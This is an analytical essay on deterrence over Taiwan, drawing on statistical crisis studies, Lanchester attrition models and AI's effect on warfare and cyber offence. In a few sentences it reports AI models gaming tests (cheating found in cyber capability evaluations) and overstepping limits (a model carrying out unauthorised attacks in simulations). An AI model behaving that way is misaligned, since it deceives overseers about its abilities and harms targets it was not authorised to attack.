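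Signorino and Tarar used the same 58 crises to estimate a model in which the outcome depends on two linked decisions. The attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Neither side fully knows what the other wants. Ordinary probit instead treats the outcome of a crisis as a single event.

The approach matters because a defender's strength affects both decisions. It makes an attack less attractive but makes the defender more willing to fight if one comes. The table gives their estimates for a defender with no nuclear weapons and no formal alliance with the protégé. The stronger defenders in the table also trade somewhat more with the protégé and sell it more arms.

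| Defender's and protégé's forces, relative to the attacker's | No attack | War | Defender gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 75% | about 0 | 96% | 4% |
| 125% | 76% | 24% | about 0 |

A very weak defender doesn't fight, so there is no war. A somewhat stronger one will fight but is too weak to deter an attack, which is the most dangerous position. Only a defender with an advantage has a good chance of keeping the peace.

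Read from the bottom up, the table shows what happens as a power loses its advantage. Falling from a modest advantage to a modest disadvantage greatly increases the danger of war, while falling much further leads to surrender. So even if we accurately forecast American decline near Taiwan, we could not tell from that alone whether to expect a war or a Chinese victory without one.

There is little reason to trust the exact percentages. Signorino and Tarar estimated 21 coefficients from 58 cases, and a model that flexible can fit the past closely without predicting well. Some of its estimates also change too abruptly to be believable. In the model, at a force ratio of 75 per cent, a defender that matches the attacker's military preparations raises the chance of successful deterrence from about zero to about 100 per cent. The general pattern is more believable because it follows from the two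 decisions themselves.

Their estimates also support Huth on local forces. With few other deterrents in place, a defender needs almost twice the attacker's troops at the front to be fairly sure of preventing an attack. If it relies on standing forces and reserves further back, it needs more than three times as many. If anything, a defender's long-term potential seems to make an attacker more willing to go to war. The attacker may want to fight before that potential becomes an army, or perhaps only very determined states challenge such defenders.

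### American commitments since 1945

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 American attempts since 1945 to deter attacks on other countries, some of them long-standing commitments and others particular crises. It counts 24 successes and 11 failures, with the other four cases still in progress. The table shows successes as a share of the 35 completed cases.

| Condition | Most favourable to deterrence | Intermediate | Least favourable |
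|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motivation | Low: 3 of 3 | Medium: 11 of 13 | High: 10 of 19 |
| Clarity of the US position | Clear: 19 of 19 | Somewhat clear: 4 of 10 | Ambiguous: 1 of 6 |
| US interests at stake | High: 19 of 22 | Medium: 5 of 11 | Low: 0 of 2 |
| Local balance | Clear US advantage: 7 of 7 | Ambiguous: 13 of 21 | Clear adversary advantage: 4 of 7 |

The clarity of American warnings distinguishes successful deterrence from failed deterrence better than the local balance of forces does. Deterrence never failed when the United States made plain both what it wanted to prevent and what it would do in response. It also never failed when the United States had a clear local advantage, but it succeeded only slightly more often when the balance was ambiguous (62 per cent) than when it was clearly unfavourable (57 per cent). In Berlin in 1948 and 1961, Soviet forces could have overrun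 the Western garrison, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

These numbers are small. If the true failure rate with a clear advantage were one in four, a run of seven successes would still occur about 13 per cent of the time. The cases also overlap, since crises over Taiwan appear alongside the long-term commitment to defend it. The researchers knew how each case ended when they judged clarity. The United States presumably makes its clearest promises where its interests are strongest, so some of the success attributed to clarity may be due to those interests.

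Mazarr and colleagues conclude that the attacker's motivation matters most and is in some ways decisive. They find that states attack out of desperation more often than out of opportunism, which counts against the claim that rivals are tempted to attack a state that loses its military edge. They still recommend keeping enough local force to prevent a quick and easy victory, even if that force could not win the battle.

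Taiwan accounts for four of the ten successes against highly motivated adversaries. During the crises of the 1950s, the United States had both a clear position and a clear local advantage. Its defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1979. For the 1996 crisis, when China fired missiles near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, Mazarr and colleagues rate the American position as only somewhat clear and the local balance as ambiguous. Deterrence still held, but the older successes are a poor guide to a future crisis in which the United States has neither a clear position nor a clear local advantage.

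Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, studied general deterrence as well as crises, which partly avoids the selection problem. They compared the locations of different kinds of American forces with later disputes and wars. Heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, had the clearest deterrent effect, especially when they were in the region but away from the likely front line. They found little if any evidence that air and naval forces had a deterrent effect. Light ground forces inside the country they were protecting were associated with more militarised disputes, though not with more wars, and this result depends heavily on Japan.

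The US Army sponsored both RAND studies, and the finding about heavy ground forces serves its interests, but the finding also has a plausible explanation. Armoured units are hard to move, so stationing them abroad shows a lasting commitment, while ships can leave within hours. Frederick and colleagues add that the effects of mobile forces may be harder to measure. They also note that deterring China might depend mainly on air and naval forces, in which case their firmest result concerns the kind of force least relevant to Taiwan.

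They also found a large difference in crises. About two-thirds of international crises escalated to major clashes or war, but only a little over a quarter did so when the United States sent forces. The United States made only about two dozen of these deployments, and its leaders may have preferred crises they expected to control. The deployments did not help the protected countries get better terms. Such deployments also offer limited protection against a fait accompli by a capable opponent that strikes with little or no warning.

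### Russia's decision in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came after all of these studies collected their data, so it is a useful check on them. The invasion force was no larger than Ukraine's regular forces of roughly 200,000. Russia had large advantages in aircraft, missiles and armour, and far greater resources, but its plan seems to have depended mainly on a rapid Ukrainian collapse.

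Like Russian leaders, many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Ukraine was strong enough to defeat the original plan, but its strength did little to deter Russian leaders because they did not believe in it. In Huth and Russett's model, Russia put *W* too high. It also had good reason to put *r* very low for the United States, because President Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops to fight. Washington threatened severe economic sanctions instead. Mazarr and colleagues had already found that economic pressure without military pressure generally failed to deter territorial aggression.

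Misjudgement may not be the whole explanation. The Russian government plainly valued control over Ukraine's future very highly, and it kept fighting long after it failed to win quickly. It may have been willing to accept a long war from the start, although leaders often continue wars they would never have begun with better information. The case supports Mearsheimer's emphasis on the expectation of a quick win. It gives much less support to the idea that a measurable change in the balance of forces triggers war, since Russia had held a great advantage over Ukraine for decades.

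### Is equal or unequal power safer?

The record is also relevant to the old dispute over whether equal power (parity) or unequal power (preponderance) is safer. Supporters of parity argue that neither side can expect an easy victory when power is equal. Supporters of preponderance reply that a much weaker state will not dare to fight and a much stronger one usually doesn't need to.

Huth and Russett reviewed the evidence in 1984 and found some support for the view that wars are more likely between near-equals, but they were unsure how to interpret it. Very unequal states may avoid war only because the weaker one gives in, and a defender does not want peace on those terms. The danger between near-equals may also come from the change in their relative power rather than from equality itself. Powell's model supports this second explanation.

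If war is most likely when forces are nearly equal, the risk near Taiwan would rise most as the United States lost a clear advantage. A further decline from rough equality to inferiority might add less to the risk of war, but more to the risk that the United States would have to concede. The RAND cases show a similar pattern. Deterrence success falls sharply between a clear advantage and an ambiguous balance, and hardly falls further as the balance worsens.

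### How much should a shift change an estimate of war?

The chance of war over some period is roughly the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that the crisis ends in an attack. Huth's data are relevant only to the second. For example, if the chance of a serious crisis over Taiwan in the next ten years is 30 per cent, and the chance that it leads to an attack is 20 per cent, the risk of war is about 6 per cent.

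If China gained a believable plan for a quick victory, a reasonable estimate would double the chance that a crisis leads to an attack, raising the overall risk to 12 per cent. If American weakness also encouraged more challenges, so that the chance of a crisis rose to 40 per cent, the overall risk would be 16 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and no study provides a precise multiplier, but an increase of about this size seems defensible. The historical record does not justify treating war as likely merely because a defender has lost its local advantage.

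A decline in overall military standing should change the estimated risk of war very little if the local defence remains strong. A local decline deserves more weight when the rival is already strongly motivated and the defender's promise is vague, as is the case with Taiwan. A clearer promise or credible reassurance could offset some of the lost military strength, although a clearer promise might provoke China.

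Most of these studies measured the balance by counting troops, weapons or industrial resources, so they can't show directly how much an AI advantage would deter an attack. Their evidence suggests that AI would matter most if it changed how quickly China could take Taiwan, or how quickly Chinese leaders thought they could.

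## Does AI make a quick victory easier or harder?

AI could speed up or slow down a conquest in several ways. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and six RAND colleagues, 2026) divides AI's effect on war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

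The seven recommend that the US military use AI to exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, a system in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. An attacker could follow this advice on how to win as easily as a defender could, so the advice alone does not show which of them AI helps.

This question involves the offence-defence balance, a term scholars use in several senses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some, including how likely states are to attack, how much damage an attack does, and how difficult attacking is. A long-range missile may favour offence in terms of damage because it can wreck a distant city, but it can't occupy one. For Taiwan, the relevant question is how hard it would be to seize the island quickly and hold it. The same paper notes that defence has usually had the advantage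 in war, and suggests asking which way AI shifts the balance rather than which side ends up ahead.

### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of very capable, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at about $80 million each. Burdette and his co-authors think AI weakens the case for that preference. A robotic aircraft needs no life support, ejection seat or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which describes the RAND report, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

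The argument relies on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let *r* and *g* be their quality, meaning how many enemy units each one destroys in a unit of time. Then

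d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

*rR*² − *gG*² = constant

Because this quantity never changes sign, the side that starts with the larger term wins. A force's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. One hundred units of quality 4 have a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000, only as much as 200 units of quality 1. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

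In the RAND report's example, 300 autonomous jets, each able to kill nine enemies for every loss, meet 950 simpler drones. Each side's strength is its kill ratio multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the jets 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND researchers suspect that this is about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. Three times as many drones would cancel it, and if a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the side with the drones spends 64 per cent as much as its opponent.

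ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is true only if the square law applies. Small changes to how the same battle unfolds reverse the result.

| How the 300 jets and 950 drones fight | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with aimed fire | Drones | About 300 |
| The drones arrive in two equal waves | Jets | About 200 |
| In one-on-one duels | Jets | About 190 |

The law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at any enemy, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. In the second row, the jets fight half the drones at a time, which breaks this assumption. The third row uses Lanchester's linear law, under which strength is quality times number, without squaring the number. A version of the linear law also applies to artillery that fires into an area without seeing its targets. MacKay adds that a small, advanced force surrounded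 by targets may fight under something like the linear law at first, because the larger force can't use all its weapons at once.

The model also leaves out reinforcements and chance, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out. It fits real battles poorly. Researchers who fitted more flexible versions to battles such as Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944 got such different results that MacKay thinks the approach is of little use for predicting any particular battle. The RAND example therefore shows that cheap mass can beat quality, which matters to a country that relies on quality, but it doesn't show that cheap mass usually will.

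Mass favours whichever side can concentrate its weapons, and an attacker has some advantage because it picks the time. If both sides add weapons, the effects may not cancel out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) summarises a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the effect of rising investment varies greatly between technologies, with missiles among those likely to favour the offence. This matters for Taiwan because an invasion would probably begin with a missile bombardment.

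### Hiding against finding

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the think tank CNAS, expects AI to make battlefields more transparent. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he argues that systems able to process huge amounts of information will make it increasingly hard for forces to hide. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another think tank, adds that this transparency favours defence but raises the risk of pre-emption. Transparency would favour defence because an attacker has to gather and move its forces, and moving forces are easier to spot than ones that have dug in.

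But an attacker can also use AI to find the defender. In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, sped up the strikes. Maven has mostly used computer vision, an older kind of AI, and only recently added models like those behind chatbots. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says that AI tools also helped combine intelligence, rank targets and put together the strikes.

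This is the best evidence that AI can help an attacker in the opening weeks of a war, when a quick victory depends on destroying the defender's missiles, aircraft and headquarters. The evidence is still limited, because the total doesn't show how many of the targets mattered or how many the United States would have hit without AI, and because bombing a country is a different task from occupying it.

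Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to help the side that is hiding. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that deception has played a modest part in war mainly because armies planned it haphazardly. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception automatically. It might generate false radio traffic, place decoys and arrange real equipment so that an enemy's sensors collect data that neither people nor AI can interpret. The hider has an advantage because it knows the truth about its own forces and can model them in detail, while the finder must rely on noisy and possibly false data.

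Part of their case is mathematical. A finder has to combine reports from many sensors to work out how many targets there are and where each is going. The RAND report notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Software often finds good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, so this obstacle is weaker than it may appear. Geist and Blumenthal reply that a clever opponent can exploit the approximations. Their stronger point is that however intelligent an AI is, it cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

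Armed forces are already acting on the idea. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI that imitates the radar, acoustic and heat signatures of equipment that isn't there. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that the Chinese military trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras and radar and to feed junk data to an opponent's systems.

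Both forecasts can be right about different targets. An invasion fleet is hard to hide because ships are large and the sea is flat, but a truck-mounted missile launcher can shelter under a bridge or in a warehouse. In 1991 the US-led coalition spent many hundreds of sorties hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers and couldn't confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors and decoys are both far better now. If AI makes ships easier to find and does less to expose launchers, it helps Taiwan more than China.

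Deception could help China most before the war begins. Chinese leaders couldn't hide an invasion fleet, but they might hide its purpose by presenting the build-up as another exercise. Mearsheimer thought in 2018 that strategic surprise had become harder since the 1980s because states were much better at penetrating each other's communications. But he also warned against underestimating how clever attackers and how obtuse their victims can be.

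### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and his co-authors expect mission command to survive, rather than give way to a single machine general or to swarms that need no general. They expect this because a unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI can make both better at using what they know, but it can't remove that difference, especially when the enemy is jamming the links between them.

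A blitzkrieg depends on officers' initiative, and many Western analysts think the Chinese military allows too little of it. Mearsheimer thought the same of the Soviet army. If these analysts are right, AI leaves this obstacle to quick victory in place. China could try to compensate with software that spots openings and directs units from headquarters, but the plan would depend on communications that the United States and Taiwan would do their best to disrupt.

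Defenders have a command problem too. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American military staffs, whose structure goes back to Napoleon, are too slow and make easy targets for Chinese missiles and cyberattacks. CSIS recommends smaller staffs that use AI agents, and expects them to cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. That could help a defender taken by surprise a good deal. But in a Taiwan crisis, much of the delay would come from politicians deciding whether to fight and from ships crossing the Pacific, which faster staff work would not speed up.

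### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while a defender has to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. They also see a danger in defending networks with AI, because an intruder who took over the AI guarding a network might gain control of the whole network.

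The most striking measurements so far concern cyber attack. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed, but the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

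By December the institute had built a much harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a business network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

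A defended military network would be harder to attack than Zero Energy, which nobody was watching for intruders and where a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards, but this matters less because a government could train or obtain a model without them. Real defenders can notice an intruder, disconnect machines and restore them from backups. Many military systems have no direct connection to the internet, and some run on specialised equipment that an attacker can't buy and practise on.

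Tests based on real software and hardware suggest that AI models' cyber capabilities are still limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this slightly earlier model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". The scores may also slightly overstate the models' abilities, since the AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

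An invader also needs the damage to happen at the right time and to last. Hackers who break in months early may be discovered, but if they wait until the last day, they may not get in. Even a well-timed attack may not have a lasting effect. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

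The greater danger to Taiwan may come from attacks on less secret networks. American forces crossing the Pacific rely on commercial shipping, ports and contractors, whose networks are more like Zero Energy than a warship's networks are. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI eases this shortage. A country that could run only a few expert intrusions at once might soon run thousands. Even if most failed, the rest could delay American help long enough to improve the odds of a quick conquest.

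Any lead in AI cyber capability is likely to be short. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, but finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it across a whole organisation.

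In 2018, Mearsheimer said he didn't know whether cyber weapons would weaken or strengthen conventional deterrence. They weaken it if the side that strikes first can paralyse the other's army through its networks, but strengthen it if the victim can still wreck the attacker's command system in return, because striking first then brings no advantage. The 2026 tests make a paralysing first strike more plausible than it was, but they measured only whether a model could break in, and his question depends on whether an army could recover.

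### Ukraine, and an invasion across water

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of cheap drones so far, and Russian forces advanced very slowly in 2025. They took the town of Avdiivka in February 2024 but did not take most of Pokrovsk, some 45 kilometres away, until about the end of 2025, an average of about 70 metres a day. Drones were a major reason for the slow pace. By 2025 they watched and attacked almost everything that moved within 10 or 15 kilometres of the front, so armoured columns rarely got far, and Russian infantry often crept forward in groups of two or three.

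After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that human pilots flew most drones by remote control, which led both sides to jam the radio links. The two armies have since turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and to software that guides a drone over the last stretch after a person has picked the target. The slowness of the war is therefore evidence about the effect of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers more than about AI, though better AI would make jamming, one of the main defences against drones, ineffective.

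Even with drones in use, an attacker can still surprise an unprepared defender and advance quickly. In August 2024, Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres within about two weeks, because the border was lightly guarded and Ukrainian commanders had kept the plan secret. Russia had recovered nearly all of it by the following spring. China would also try to catch the defender unprepared.

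The Ukrainian evidence is also weakest for the opening days of a war. When the Russian advance on Kyiv failed in early 2022, neither side had many of the small attack drones that later dominated the front. Artillery, anti-tank missiles and poor Russian planning did more to stop the advance. Drones have since made a long war slower, but Taiwan would need them to stop an invasion at the start.

The evidence that defenders have the advantage is clearer at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet it used missiles and remote-controlled boats to sink several Russian warships and drive most of the Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. Chinese ships invading Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water, approach one of the few suitable beaches, and return for more troops.

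Lanchester's square law helps show why the return trips matter. Suppose 1,000 attackers face 500 defenders of the same quality. If they all fight at once, the attackers win with about 870 left. If ships can carry only 200 attackers at a time, and the defenders destroy each group before the next arrives, the defenders win with about 220 left. These figures are invented and assume that the defenders are already at the right beach. China would use its missiles and drones to stop them from getting there, and faster targeting would help it most with that task.

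Other differences between the two wars favour China. Ukraine receives weapons over land from Poland, but China could cut Taiwan off by sea and air, and the sensors that would expose an invasion fleet would also expose supply ships. Taiwan would at first have to fight with the weapons it had stockpiled. The most important part of the war might also last only weeks, leaving little time to adapt drones to the enemy's jamming, which both sides in Ukraine have had years to do.

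Jamming in the Taiwan Strait would also be intense, and the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons because remote control may be impossible there. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can put AI into physical autonomous systems on a large scale soon. If it can't, the defence of the strait will depend more on mines, submarines and ordinary anti-ship missiles, which already make an invasion dangerous.

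### How much does technology matter?

Mearsheimer doubts that AI will change how likely deterrence is to work. He accepts that the available weapons affect a government's military calculations, but he thinks the crucial factor is how armies use them. New weapons appeared throughout the period he studied, including precision-guided munitions, the subject of his first published article, but in his view none of them changed the basic logic of deterrence.

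The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the fullest case for this view in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He argued that since about 1917 success in land war has depended mainly on what he calls the modern system, in which attackers use cover, dispersion and suppressing fire and combine different kinds of forces, while defenders spread out in depth and keep reserves. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines with much the same weapons that had produced years of stalemate. In July 1944 British armoured divisions with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans failed to break through a deep German defence near Caen.

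In 2023, Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine. Ukraine's 2022 offensive near Kharkiv succeeded against thin defences, and its 2023 offensive failed against deep ones, although the technology had changed little in between. This is a strong argument against treating any new weapon as decisive. But Biddle was writing before drones saturated the front, and by 2025 even dispersed soldiers under cover were in danger. The skills he describes still matter, but AI has probably made them harder to use. His evidence also comes from land warfare, where troops can dig in and hide, while ships have fewer ways to protect themselves once they are seen.

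Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay raised a different objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), arguing that AI works best with plentiful, reliable data and a clear idea of what counts as success. Businesses often have both, but war is full of rare events, deliberate deception and disputed aims. They therefore expected AI to make human judgement more important, and wars between armies that use it to bring confusion and friction rather than rapid robotic victories.

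Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about AI that mostly made predictions from past data, and that description is now out of date. On Zero Energy, a model worked for hours on an unfamiliar network and found its own route through it. The task still met the conditions they said AI needs, since the goal was clear and the model could tell almost at once whether a step had worked. A commander deciding whether an enemy is about to collapse gets no such feedback. The AI Security Institute also reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Greater skill at a task has evidently not brought better judgement about whether to do it. Their argument about what AI can do has therefore weakened, but their argument about judgement still looks sound.

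The evidence supports the claim that AI can shift the conventional balance, though not always towards the attacker. If China and the defenders of Taiwan adopt it equally well, it will probably make a quick conquest harder, because an invasion fleet has to cross open water while the defenders can hide. The main exceptions are the opening strikes and cyberattacks on the networks needed to bring help. Unequal adoption is more dangerous. If China could find Taiwan's launchers quickly, and the defenders had few drones and slow command staffs, China might reasonably raise its estimate of a quick win enough to make an attack look worthwhile.

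## Is the United States losing its edge, and is AI the reason?

The danger over Taiwan depends partly on which side is slower to adopt AI. American officials and advisers have warned for more than a decade that the United States is losing its military lead over China, and they usually propose AI as part of the solution. Their evidence of decline is mostly about missiles, ships and factories. There is much less evidence about which side uses AI better.

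### A decade of warnings

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that the country could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air and in space for granted. He announced a search for new technologies, an effort officials soon called the third offset strategy. An offset strategy uses better weapons to make up for an opponent's other advantages, such as larger forces. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the effort and expected the US advantage to come mainly from AI and autonomous machines.

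Work and Greg Grant later set out the reasoning in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). In the 1950s, President Eisenhower offset the larger Soviet army with battlefield nuclear weapons. That threat lost credibility once the Soviet nuclear arsenal matched the American one, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to guided conventional weapons. In 1982 it demonstrated Assault Breaker, which used an airborne radar and a ground station to direct missiles at tanks far behind the front. Soviet generals concluded that such weapons could have effects comparable to small nuclear weapons, and Work and Grant believe this strengthened deterrence in Europe.

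Their warning, which doesn't depend on AI, is that a nuclear-armed rival may probe more aggressively if a conventional advantage weakens, and that the probing may end in an open clash.

Work and Grant argue that China has pursued its own offset strategy since the 1990s, aimed at American technology and divided into three phases. China would start from technological inferiority, then reach rough parity in guided weapons, which might be enough to deter American intervention, and finally surpass the United States and push its forces back to Guam or beyond. They infer these phases from what China has bought and written, and concede that Chinese strategists don't describe their aims this way.

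They list five lines of effort: espionage combined with military use of civilian technology, attacks on American command networks, a large missile arsenal for striking first, secret weapons held back for wartime, and, last, leadership in AI. China's military spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, and AI had little to do with that increase.

AI became central to the argument after Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work was vice-chair. In 2019 it warned that AI and renewed great-power competition would test American military superiority, and its final report in 2021 called for the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025.

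Schmidt later founded SCSP, whose 2025 Offset-X report describes an imagined American defeat over Taiwan in 2027. In the story, months of Chinese exercises wear out American ships and make American forces less alert. China then uses cyberattacks to disrupt ports and other infrastructure, including some in the continental United States, while drones, satellites and uncrewed vessels help it strike at long range and hunt submarines. SCSP calls the story hypothetical but plausible. It illustrates the fear well, but it isn't evidence that the United States would lose.

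Kuntz makes a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a CSIS report from June 2025. She writes that the American ability to deter war in important regions "is fading", and attributes this to Chinese guided missiles, better aircraft, larger forces and the distance American reinforcements have to travel. She sees AI as a possible remedy and wants a theatre-wide network that would find an invading force, assign a weapon to each target and fire, perhaps without waiting for a human decision.

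To show why speed matters, Kuntz imagines Warsaw Pact tanks 100 miles from a West German border with no NATO army behind it. Heavy forces could not get there in time, so only missiles could stop the tanks. The Taiwan Strait is also about 100 miles wide. But she warns that the Pentagon cannot yet predict how accurate the AI in such a network would be, and so cannot responsibly rely on it.

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) instead maintains that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI and must extend the lead. It calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. It wants new commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

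A small group of people has shaped much of this case. Work led the third offset, wrote the account of China's strategy, helped to run the commission and now advises SCSP. Schmidt's companies make military drones. Their experience gives their views weight, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Pentagon claims a US lead and SCSP warns of losing it, yet both recommend faster adoption, so the recommendation doesn't show who is ahead.

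### The forces around Taiwan

In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (July 2026), three American specialists compared the US and Chinese militaries. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, says the United States has significant advantages in submarines, aircraft carriers, missile defence, foreign bases and long-distance logistics, but he thinks China's advantages matter more in a war over Taiwan. Chinese missiles can strike every American base, port and airfield from Okinawa to beyond Guam, and almost none of these sites is protected against precision weapons. Culver expects China to come out ahead if the war depends on who runs out of munitions first.

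Bruce Jones argues that China has the advantage in surface naval warfare and air defence inside the First Island Chain, while the United States has the advantage under the sea and in space. Michael O'Hanlon objects that China is not even close to parity overall. He points to American combat experience, stealth aircraft, carrier operations and a navy with twice the tonnage of China's, though fewer ships.

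Much of this disagreement arises because O'Hanlon mostly describes the overall balance, while Culver and Bruce Jones describe the local one. Past crises suggest that the local balance matters more for deterrence, and there the American edge has clearly shrunk. In 1996, according to Work and Grant, China could not track the carrier groups the United States sent to the area. Culver now ranks Chinese anti-ship missiles as the best in the world.

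All three specialists agree that the United States leads in undersea warfare, and American submarines could do great damage to an invasion fleet. Culver warns that this lead could shrink quickly. Almost half of the 50 American attack submarines are ageing Los Angeles-class boats, the newest of which entered service in 1996, and China has three large new submarine yards. Bruce Jones adds that an effective undersea campaign would require sustained strikes on the Chinese mainland, which would risk nuclear escalation.

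AI barely comes up in their exchange. Bruce Jones mentions it once, as a growing aid to Chinese cyberattacks on American satellites.

Official assessments emphasize hardware just as much. Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, writes that the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China described a "historic" build-up that leaves the United States increasingly vulnerable. A year later Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke at the forum where Hagel had announced the third offset. Altman (2026), in *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, reports Paparo's figures, which show that China added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles in the previous 18 months. China's satellites have increased from 274 in 2021 to more than 1,200.

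China may now also spend more than the United States on military equipment. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. A modest error in the estimate would erase that gap. But the United States has to spread its equipment around the world, while China can concentrate on its own region.

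Equipment doesn't guarantee skill, and the Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979. For *Peace Disease* (2026), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman interviewed American, Taiwanese, Japanese and other personnel who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They found likely weaknesses in anti-submarine warfare, in operations that combine several services, and in a command system that divides authority between a military commander and a political commissar. Corruption may have left China with defective weapons and false training records. Culver notes that Xi Jinping has dismissed at least 53 per cent of three- and four-star officers since 2024.

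Jones and colleagues also expect China to have serious difficulty with dynamic targeting, or finding and hitting targets that were not in the original plan. Taiwan's mobile missile launchers are this kind of target. Similarly, according to a War on the Rocks summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report, the Chinese services would struggle to coordinate urgent strikes and to check what they had destroyed. Better AI could therefore help China where it is weak, although software alone will not make rival services share information.

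The Pentagon concluded that China was making progress towards its 2027 goals for a Taiwan war despite the purges (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). Specialists disagree about how far China has progressed. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once held Paparo's command, argued in 2026 that China cannot conquer Taiwan now or in the near future, mainly because it has too few amphibious ships.

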